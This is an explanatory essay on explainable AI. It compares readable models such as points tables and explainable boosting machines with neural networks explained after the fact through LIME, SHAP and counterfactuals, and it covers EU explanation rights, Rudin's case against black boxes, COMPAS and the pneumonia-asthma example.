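# Glass-box models and explained black boxes: what explanations cost and whether they help users

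## Black-box models, glass-box models and what an explanation is for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to help people understand why a predictive model produced a given output. Such a model might estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient has pneumonia, and someone then acts on the estimate. The builder can use a model simple enough for people to read, or train whatever model predicts best and use a separate method to explain its predictions afterwards. The model that predicts best is often a neural network (layers of arithmetic whose numbers are learned from past cases) or a combination of many models.

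Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year, owes $21,000, has held her job for three years and has never missed a payment. She applies for a loan. The first lender scores her with this table and approves anyone who reaches 50 points:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Time in current job | under 2 years: 0; from 2 to under 5 years: 10; 5 years or more: 20 |
| Debt as a share of yearly income | over 40%: 0; from 20% to 40%: 15; under 20%: 30 |
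| Missed payments in the past two years | two or more: 0; one: 10; none: 30 |

She gets 10 points for her job, none for her debt (42% of her income) and 30 for her payment record. Her total is 40, so the lender refuses her. The lender can give her the table, which fully explains her score. She can then check the addition and see whether the lender has her debt wrong. With $1,000 less debt, she would have qualified, because her debt would have been exactly 40% of her income and her score would have been 55.

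The second lender feeds the same facts, and a couple of hundred more from her credit file, into a neural network. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through several layers, using perhaps a hundred thousand learned weights, and estimates her chance of default at 23%. This lender refuses anyone above 20%. It can truthfully tell her what data it used, her score, the cutoff, and how often borrowers with such scores have defaulted. It could print out every weight, which would be a complete account but no use to her. It can also change her debt to $20,000, run the network again and tell her the new score. But without some further method, it can't honestly tell her that it refused her because of her debt. No part of the network corresponds to debt the way a row of the table does, and the effect of her debt on the score may depend on everything else in her file.

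### What makes a box black

A black-box model is one whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in a 2019 paper against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, includes both kinds. A model can be secret without being complicated, or the reverse. If the first lender keeps its points table secret, the table is a black box to applicants, even though any clerk at the bank could follow it. Publishing the table would solve that problem, but the second lender's network would still be too complicated to follow even if the lender published all its weights.

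A glass-box model, also called an inherently interpretable model, has a form deliberately limited so that people can read how it reaches each prediction. Points tables are the oldest kind. Others are short decision trees, or flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, and additive models, which add up a separate term for each feature (an input, such as debt) or pair of features.

How readable a model is depends on its size and its reader, so it makes little sense to call a whole family of models interpretable without specifying both. Anyone can take in three rows of points. If there are three hundred, a patient reader can still check any line of the sum, but nobody can hold the whole thing in mind. A decision tree with five endpoints is a glass box, but the same software may also produce one with five thousand, which hardly is. A statistician can read a curve of risk against age at a glance, but many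 loan applicants could not.

A readable model can still be a bad one. The applicant can see from the table exactly how the lender scores debt, but the table is not evidence that debt causes default or that 40% was a sensible cutoff.

### Explaining a model after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced by a separate method, of a trained model's prediction. Because the account is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which the account matches the model.

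*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the loose use of "interpretability" and "explainability" in the field. It adopts a definition of explainability that requires an explanation to be both accurate and easy for a person to understand. These requirements conflict for the second lender, because a printout of the weights is accurate but hard to understand, while "too much debt" is easy to understand but may be false.

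Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction (why did this applicant score 23%?), while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour (which features matter most across all applicants?). The points table provides both. With a network, the lender usually needs a different method for each. Reading one as the other is a mistake, because debt may be the most influential feature across the loan book but have almost no effect on a particular applicant's score.

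Users mostly meet post-hoc explanations in one of three forms.

Feature attributions give each feature a number for its share in the prediction. Suppose the network's average estimate is a 12% chance of default, so that the applicant is 11 percentage points above average. An attribution method might assign +8 points to her debt, +5 to her short time in the job, −4 to her clean payment record and +2 to everything else. These numbers summarise a calculation that may never have treated debt separately, whereas the points in the first lender's table are the model itself. The two are easy to confuse because in several popular attribution methods the numbers add up to the gap, as they do here. Different methods can also split the same 11 points differently. The applicant can't work out from the numbers what to do, since a share of +8 for debt doesn't show whether paying off $1,000 would be enough.

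Counterfactual explanations answer that question by describing a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified." The lender can verify this by running the model on the altered file, so a counterfactual can be true even of a network that nobody understands. But each counterfactual is only a partial explanation. Even in the three-row table, two more years in her job would also have brought the applicant to 50 points. With two hundred features there may be a great many counterfactuals, and whoever picks which one she hears has a good deal of influence over what she thinks the reason was. Some will be useless to her, such as "if you were ten years older." A counterfactual also describes only the model as it was that day, so if the lender retrains it before she reapplies, paying off the $1,000 may not help.

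The third form of explanation is a set of similar examples. The lender might tell her that of the 50 past borrowers whose files most resemble hers, 11 defaulted. A radiologist might see earlier scans with confirmed diagnoses next to the new one. People find cases easy to reason about. But somebody has to define "resemble", and if that definition is unrelated to how the network compares files, she learns about past borrowers but little about the network.

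### Who is asking

The best form depends on who wants the explanation and what for. Paterakis and colleagues sort users by their knowledge of AI into data scientists, data analysts and domain experts, such as doctors or road-safety managers, and compile 112 questions these users might ask. They also describe a problem that arises when one group hands a model over to another. The engineers provide a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The people who have to decide then ask questions they can't answer from the list: why one variable outranks another, how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data.

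That grouping covers people who work with the model. The loan case also involves the applicant, and possibly an auditor or regulator. The applicant wants to know whether the lender had its facts right, whether she has grounds to contest the decision, and what she could change before applying again. A local explanation is enough for her, and a counterfactual is often the most useful kind.

The professional who uses the prediction, here a loan officer, has the harder task of judging whether the model is right this time. An explanation of how the model reached 23% helps the officer do this only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. Even an entirely faithful explanation can fail this test, because an officer who learns that debt drove the score may not know whether it should have.

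Developers look for faults, such as the network relying on a code that the bank's staff enter only after a borrower has stopped paying. For that they need global explanations or hundreds of local ones, and they can tolerate technical output that would baffle everyone else. An auditor has to judge whether the model treats people lawfully as a group, and one applicant's explanation provides almost no evidence of that. Error rates for different groups of applicants may be more useful to the auditor than any explanation.

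### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as whether the loan officer acts on the model's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, stresses this distinction because trust and reliance can differ in either direction. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice. Higher trust scores on a questionnaire are therefore weak evidence that people are making better decisions.

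What matters for the decision is whether people follow the advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong:

| | The user follows it | The user ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | appropriate reliance | underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | overreliance | appropriate reliance on one's own judgment |

To fill in this table, experimenters need to know what the officer would have decided without the model's advice. If she would have refused the applicant anyway, they can't tell from her agreement whether she relied on the model. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore proceed in steps. Typically, the participant answers, sees the advice and can then revise the answer.

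Trust calibration is the match between how far a user trusts a model and how often the model is right. Calibration alone isn't enough for a user to make good decisions. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user who knows this follows it 80 times but can't tell which cases it gets wrong. On average, she follows 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and overrides 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Although her overall trust matches the model's accuracy, she is correct in only 68 cases, 12 fewer than if she had always followed the model. To beat the model, she has to tell its good advice from its bad advice case by case, and an explanation would have to improve her ability to do that.

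### What European law requires

The applicant's need for an explanation has legal backing in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear how much information this required until 27 February 2025, when the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* recounts.

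The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, the description must let people understand which of their personal data the company used. Handing over an algorithm alone would not satisfy this requirement, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might. This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. Trade secrecy is not a complete defence, because a company may have to show the protected information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A post-hoc account that misdescribes a neural network would seem to fall short of the requirement to describe what was "actually applied".

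The GDPR right may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the regulation, including Article 22, its rule on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in the summer of 2026, so the existing text remained in force.

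Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes credit scoring, and the right applies even when a loan officer uses the score to make the decision herself, whereas the GDPR's rule covers only solely automated decisions. But the right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, which is one reason AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects its practical effect to be limited.

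Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Union's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change it. But the amendments postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. They also provide that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use by then only if the design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, but the lender seems to have the stronger case. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a private bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged could stay outside Article 86 well beyond 2027, and its applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.

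Neither right requires a lender to use a glass box. The lender with the points table can comply by showing the applicant her scores and the cutoff, but the lender with the network needs a post-hoc method that describes the network accurately.

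## The case for using models that users can read directly

European law lets a lender use a neural network as long as the lender can accurately describe what the network did. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that nobody can rely on a separate explanation to provide that description. For decisions with serious consequences, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, the paper argues that courts, hospitals and banks should instead use models people can read. It also claims that glass boxes usually predict about as well as black boxes, but its case against explanations doesn't depend on that claim.

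### Why Rudin thinks explanations must be wrong

Rudin's slogan "Explanations must be wrong" uses "explanation" fairly narrowly, to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first model's behaviour. Suppose the lender fits a short decision tree to its network's outputs. If the tree matched the network for every possible applicant, the lender could replace the network with the tree. If the lender still needs the network, the two must differ for some applicants, and the tree is wrong about the network in those cases.

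The reasoning holds for explanations of this kind, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals. A counterfactual can be exactly true of the network but could never replace it, because it covers only two versions of one file. Rudin objects that the applicant should hear the change that is easiest for her, and the lender doesn't know whether that is saving money or getting a better-paid job. This is a fair objection to the usefulness of counterfactuals, but it doesn't show that they are false.

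She gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases and so is wrong in the other 10%. If one explanation in ten is wrong, she argues, people can't rely on any of them, and so they can't trust the black box either.

This argument overlooks two points. The lender can run both models on every applicant and withhold the tree's explanation when the tree approves someone the network refuses. It therefore knows which tenth of the explanations are wrong, at least about the outcome. A bad explanation of the network is also no reason to think that the network predicts badly, since the lender can check its predictions against actual repayments. However, the 90% figure overstates how good the explanations are, because two models can agree on the outcome for entirely different reasons.

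Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving jail. Most such models use age and criminal history and leave out race. But race is correlated with both in all the data she has worked with, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce many of its predictions from race. Suppose a black box predicts arrest for anyone with more than three past offences. Suppose also that 90 of the 100 people for whom it predicts arrest are black, as are 10 of the 100 for whom it doesn't, which is a far stronger correlation than real data would show. The rule "predict arrest if the person is black" then agrees with the black box on 180 of the 200 people, or 90%. But it wrongly explains all 200 predictions, because the black box had no data on race.

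Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores, and claimed that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Criminologists, including Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, objected to the statistics at the time. Rudin adds that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model could have attributed the effect of something else to race. COMPAS may still treat black defendants unfairly, but a model fitted to its scores can't establish what went into them.

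This mistake is easier to avoid when the explainer can run the black box. A method that alters the model's inputs and records how the output changes would never identify race as a factor, since race isn't an input, although it could still be wrong about the inputs the model does use. With COMPAS, outsiders had only the scores. Rudin's remedy is to call these second models "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

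An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a photograph that most affected a network's output. Rudin prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first could easily believe they knew why the network had recognised a dog.

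### Fleisher's reply: explanations as useful falsehoods

The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts most of Rudin's facts but rejects her conclusion. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), he restates the objection as an argument with three premises: the explanation model computes a different function from the black box, it sometimes gives different predictions, and a model with both faults probably can't give anyone a significant degree of understanding. He calls the first two premises "clearly true" but denies the third, because many scientific models have both faults.

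His main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law treats gas molecules as if they didn't interact, a kind of deliberate falsehood that philosophers of science call an idealisation. Because real molecules do interact, the law's predictions go wrong at high pressure, but students who learn it still come to understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside.

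Fleisher applies the idea to LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple formula to the black box's behaviour nearby. For the loan applicant, LIME would make many altered copies of her file, with a little more debt in one and less time in her job in another, and run the network on each. It would then fit a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to her real file. The weights show which features mattered. The sum is false as a description of the network, but Fleisher argues that its falsehoods are useful in the way the gas law's are. In his view, they make the sum simple enough to follow, and they show which features are minor by setting them to zero. They also keep the focus on small changes, the ones an applicant could actually make. He can also point to a case where LIME revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies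 by the snow in the background.

An explanation can be false in places and still be useful, so Rudin's slogan isn't enough on its own to support her conclusion. But physicists know where the ideal gas law fails, and they can confirm that adding terms for the interactions between molecules barely changes the answer at low pressure. A loan officer looking at LIME's weights usually doesn't know where they are wrong or how much the errors matter.

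In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees that an explanation can be an idealisation but asks whether current explanations are good ones. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch pollution model from 2021 which, to save computing, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later dropped the shortcut. One check she proposes is to remove every feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box still makes the same decision, but she knew of no experiment that had done this. She judges that LIME and SHAP, another popular attribution method, often fail as idealisations, partly because researchers have made both hide the feature that mattered most. Most people who receive an explanation of a prediction also don't know which parts of it are false, whereas physicists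 do know this about the gas law.

Fleisher concedes much of this. He notes that LIME and SHAP sometimes disagree about which features drove the same decision, and allows that successful uses may be rare for now. He claims only that there is no reason in principle to give up on these methods. He also holds that if a bank tells a refused applicant that her income was too low when the decision depended on something else, it has failed to respect her right to an explanation. Rudin worries about the same cases, so the two are closer on high-stakes decisions than they first appear. Fleisher even agrees that there is "strong reason" to use a glass box where it is comparably accurate, and much of their remaining disagreement is about how often that is the case.

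### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main evidence that it happens in criminal justice is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, owns it. The questionnaire behind it has more than 130 items, some of them as personal as whether the defendant's mother was ever arrested, and the formula is a trade secret. Rudin sets it against this list, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

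1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and of missed arrests.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but it came from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that Rudin developed with colleagues. According to Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017), CORELS compares new offenders with similar past ones and divides them into "buckets". It looks for the list with the lowest value of

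share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Trying every possible list could take longer than anyone will ever have, so CORELS uses mathematical theorems to discard huge numbers of lists without trying them. It found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

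Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, similarly found that a linear formula with two features nearly matched COMPAS, and that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

None of this makes the list a good way to decide who stays in jail. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) don't recommend using a nearly identical version, whose first rule predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with a clean record. Anyone can read that rule and object to it, but a defendant given a COMPAS score doesn't know what to object to.

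He may not be able to find a clerical mistake either. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* describes a Mr Rodríguez, who failed to get parole because his COMPAS form was filled in incorrectly. Rudin's arithmetic suggests that such forms could be common. If staff get each of the 130 entries wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). The list needs only age, sex and the number of past offences, so at the same error rate about 3% of its forms would contain one.

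The 73% figure assumes a 1% chance of error in each entry, and many errors would leave a defendant's score unchanged. Not every COMPAS score uses every answer, either. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent reoffending depends on at most 26 of 137 variables, which would lower the chance of at least one error to about 23% (1 − 0.99^26). A model with fewer inputs also reduces typing errors whether or not it is readable, and a readable model with 130 inputs would be just as prone to them. Readability helps afterwards, when the defendant can go through the sum and find the wrong entry.

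A readable model also helps judges, who have to combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. With a points table, a judge could see that the crime was missing and how much a past offence counted, so she could use those points as a scale for her own adjustment instead of guessing. In the Loomis case in 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court still let judges use COMPAS, reasoning that the score was only advisory. The reports judges receive must warn them that COMPAS's owner keeps the weights secret.

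COMPAS is an odd choice of evidence against neural networks, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin writes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The case is strong evidence against secrecy, and against asking 130 questions when three answers predict as well, but it is little evidence against a network that nobody could follow even with full access. Jails still use COMPAS. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 report, assesses its accuracy at a county jail in New Mexico.

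### How an additive model explains itself

Rule lists and points tables are blunt instruments. In the first lender's table, an applicant whose debts are 40.1% of her income gets 15 points fewer than one at exactly 40%. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, is a glass box that can make finer distinctions. It is an additive model, and its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

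For a loan, E[y] is the probability p of default. The function g turns p into log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that the model can add up any number of contributions while the probability stays between 0 and 100%. The intercept β₀ is everyone's starting score. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the number to add for each value of one feature, such as debt. Each fᵢⱼ is a grid that does the same for a pair of features, and the model includes only a few selected pairs.

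Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how the software learns the curves. It starts with a crude prediction, measures the errors, and fits a very small decision tree to them using only one feature, say debt. If people with debts above 40% of income defaulted more often than predicted, the tree raises their scores a little. The software then recalculates the errors and moves on to the next feature, perhaps time in the job, cycling through all the features many times. Ordinary boosting also adds up small trees, but each tree can mix several features, so nobody can separate the result into one curve per feature. In an EBM, every debt tree depends on debt alone, so the software can add these trees together into one debt curve and then discard them.

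It then searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter jointly and keeps the most useful ones. Finally, it averages the curves from several models trained on different samples of the data, which makes the curves more stable. To make a prediction, it looks up one number per term and adds the numbers.

Here is how an EBM might score the applicant from the first example, with invented numbers:

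| Term | Her value | Added to her score |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | same for everyone | −2.0 |
| Debt as a share of yearly income | 42% | +0.9 |
| Time in current job | 3 years | +0.3 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | none | −0.5 |
| Debt and time in job together | 42%, 3 years | +0.2 |
| Total | | −1.1 |

Her probability of default is 1/(1 + e^1.1), or about 25%. The intercept alone would have given 12%. A lender with a 20% cutoff would refuse her. Suppose the debt term falls to +0.6 and the pair term to +0.1 at a debt of 40%. Her total becomes −1.5 and her probability about 18%, so she gets the loan.

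The table looks much like a feature attribution, but it shows the numbers the model itself adds up, as the first lender's points do, so it can't differ from what the model computes.

The model still isn't easy to read. Few applicants think in log odds, and this applicant will find her debt in two different rows. Size is a bigger problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used an additive model of this kind to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The model had 4,456 terms. To show how it worked, the paper listed the six terms that most increased the risk for each of three patients. Each of those numbers is exact, but a doctor who reads only six of them is again relying on a partial account.

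### What the pneumonia model revealed

Caruana and colleagues also describe a fault that people found only because they could read a model. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

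The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their death rate. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the fault, because those asthmatics had gone to intensive care too, so the rule would have made the predictions more accurate.

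The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with that, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received extra care and so appeared to be safe. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, although it was less accurate. It too had learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct the weight by hand.

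Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets and kept the rest for testing. The model had a term for each of 46 features and for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and this time the effect had its own graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. In his 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explained that nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rule about it. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently,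 whoever compiled the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

They could fix the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. Since each term averages zero across the training patients, deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

Neither repair is perfect. Deletion treats asthma as harmless, but asthmatics who stay out of hospital are at much higher risk. To redraw the graph, doctors need to know how much higher, which is hard to estimate from the data because so few asthmatics went without intensive care. Wheezing, another of the 46 features, may carry part of the same pattern.

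Someone who knew medicine had to look at the graph to realise that it was absurd as a guide to treatment. The graph does make sense for some other purposes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get.

A researcher with a neural network could have found the asthma pattern by running the same patient's file with and without asthma, but she would have had to suspect asthma first or test every feature this way. With the additive model, she could look through all 56 terms and notice whatever seemed wrong, though this would be much harder with 4,456 terms.

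### Rudin's two policy proposals

Rudin wants governments to push organisations towards glass-box models. The stronger of her two proposals would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a glass box with the same performance exists. Selling a black box anyway might count as false advertising. Companies that now charge for each prediction would lose income, so she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. She admits that too broad a rule could deter companies from useful work.

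The rule would matter only if accurate glass boxes are common. Rudin expects them to be. She calls all the models whose accuracy is close to the best available the Rashomon set. When data are limited, many different models often fit them about equally well, and the larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. She offers this as a hypothesis, which seems reasonable for data like criminal records.

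Enforcing the rule would be difficult. A company's failure to find a glass box doesn't prove that none exists, and two models may perform equally well on one measure or group of people but not on another. Rudin also insists that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, so a regulator would have to decide whether a model with 4,456 terms counted as interpretable.

Rudin's weaker proposal avoids the first of these problems. Any organisation that introduced a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The lender with the neural network, for instance, would publish how well a points table or an EBM predicted defaults among the same borrowers, and others could judge whether the network's extra accuracy was worth having. The lender would have to try a glass box, though it might not try very hard. Rudin thinks the risk of criticism would keep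 organisations honest, but in the same paper she complains that machine-learning researchers, who also face criticism, tune rival methods badly to make their own look better. The requirement would work best where outsiders could get the data and build a better glass box themselves, as Rudin and her colleagues did with the Broward County records, but this would be much harder with private credit files.

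## The case for keeping the black box

If the lender's network predicted defaults better than any glass box, the lender could defend keeping it in two ways. It could argue that post-hoc explanations give applicants and loan officers what they need, so nobody has to give up the extra accuracy. Or it could argue that good test results are enough reason to trust a model, whether or not anyone can explain it. People often conflate these arguments, but only the first depends on the explanations being true. Some of the harshest critics of post-hoc explanations would keep the black box and test it instead.

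### Accuracy first, explanation afterwards

Wrong predictions harm people whether or not anyone can read the model. If a network misses 8 in every 100 cancers and the best readable model misses 10, the readable model would miss 200 more among 10,000 patients with cancer.

How much this matters depends on the size of the gap and where it comes from. The asthma pattern made predictions about pneumonia patients more accurate, so a better score can result from a fault. The patient's outcome also depends on what the doctor does with the prediction. If doctors can catch some of the readable model's mistakes, a gap of two in a hundred could disappear.

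Anyone who keeps a black box for its accuracy has to accept an imperfect explanation, so it helps to measure how imperfect it is. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proposes adding up the effects that the explanation gives to each feature, without adjusting them to improve the match, and checking how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions for new cases. But a sum of separate effects can't reproduce whatever makes the black box more accurate than an additive model. If the network is more accurate because it treats debt differently for people in new jobs, an explanation with one curve for debt and another for time in the job leaves out the reason for keeping the network.

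The argument from accuracy is strongest for images, sound and text. A credit file contains items that already have meaning, such as debts and missed payments, and a points table can give each one a row. A chest X-ray consists of a million or so brightness values. An additive model could give every pixel its own curve, but the curves would mean nothing, because the same pixel shows rib in one patient and lung in the next. A neural network learns its own features, from edges up to shapes, but they have no names. Rudin's claim that simple models usually do as well as black boxes covers only data with meaningful features, and she acknowledges deep learning's major gains in computer vision. She thinks researchers can still build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare new images with earlier cases, though such models are harder to read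 than a points table.

A separate explanation method is also flexible. LIME only needs to run the model, so a bank can replace its network every year and keep the same explanation software. The bank can also give the applicant a counterfactual, the loan officer feature attributions and the developer a global summary, all from one network. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that no single post-hoc method satisfies everyone, but that is a reason to use several. The more serious problem is that when LIME and SHAP disagree about a decision, the lender can choose between them and has an interest in picking the explanation that is hardest to challenge. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites 2022 research which found that post-hoc explanations don't serve their purpose in many legal contexts, and a dispute over a refused loan could easily become a legal one.

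*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of keeping the black box. It accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a network does, but replies that doctors' explanations often don't match the process behind their own judgments either, and people still rely on them. It argues that a doctor has a "functional understanding" of the system if she can predict how its output would change with different patient data, and that this helps her decide how much weight to give the output. It cites an experiment in which radiologists judged X-rays more accurately with highlighted images. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* likewise argues that the field is broadly right to put intelligibility ahead of completeness.

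The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, because a colleague can question a doctor, ask what would change her mind and hold her to the answer next time. Hatherley and colleagues give a better objection in a footnote. A manager says he is rejecting a proposal because there is no money for it, when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but if someone finds the money, he will still say no. In the same way, a false explanation may justify a refusal and still lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

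### The argument for counterfactuals

Counterfactuals avoid that problem as long as the model stays the same. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving them for all automated decisions, including favourable ones. They argued that a person might want an explanation to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a different one next time, and that none of these aims requires knowing how the model works inside. People probably couldn't take in the inner workings anyway, since a network may have more than ten million parameters and a person can hold about seven items in mind.

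Their method looks for the smallest change that produces the result she wants. It searches for an altered file x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real file, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered version, and y′ is the output she wants, say a 20% risk of default. The first term penalises missing that target, and the method raises λ until the result is close enough. The second term, d, is the total size of the changes. To make dollars comparable with years, the method divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between people.

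Suppose debt typically varies by $10,000 and time in a job by four years, and that either $1,000 less debt or two more years in her job would bring the network's estimate down to 20%. Divided by these typical amounts, the change in debt is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, and the change in job time is 2/4, or 0.5. The change in debt is smaller, so the lender tells her about that. The smallest change isn't always the most useful, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several, chosen partly by what the person can alter.

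The argument is most persuasive when a rejected loan applicant wants to contest the decision. The GDPR lets her correct inaccurate data, but that helps little if the lender holds thousands of entries and she doesn't know which ones mattered. If the lender tells her that she would have qualified with a debt of $20,000 instead of $21,000, and she actually owes $12,000, she knows which entry to dispute.

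She still can't tell whether the model treated her fairly. If it also marked her down for her postcode, the counterfactual about her debt would still be true, but she would not learn about the postcode. Acting on a counterfactual can also change other things. If she raises her income by switching careers, her time in the job resets to zero. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a counterfactual can cover several changes at once. They also suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set time, which would protect her if the lender retrained the model in the meantime.

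"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision, so counterfactuals would go beyond what it required. That reading is now out of date, and since the CJEU's 2025 ruling a counterfactual alone may no longer satisfy the law.

### Profit, secrecy and gaming

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to appeal to companies too, because counterfactuals reveal little about the model. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer black boxes, since nobody will keep paying for each prediction from a three-rule list they could copy. Rudin objects that the seller takes the profit while other people suffer from the model's mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a BreezoMeter model that rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash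 on their cars. The model is proprietary, so she expects that outsiders will never find out what went wrong.

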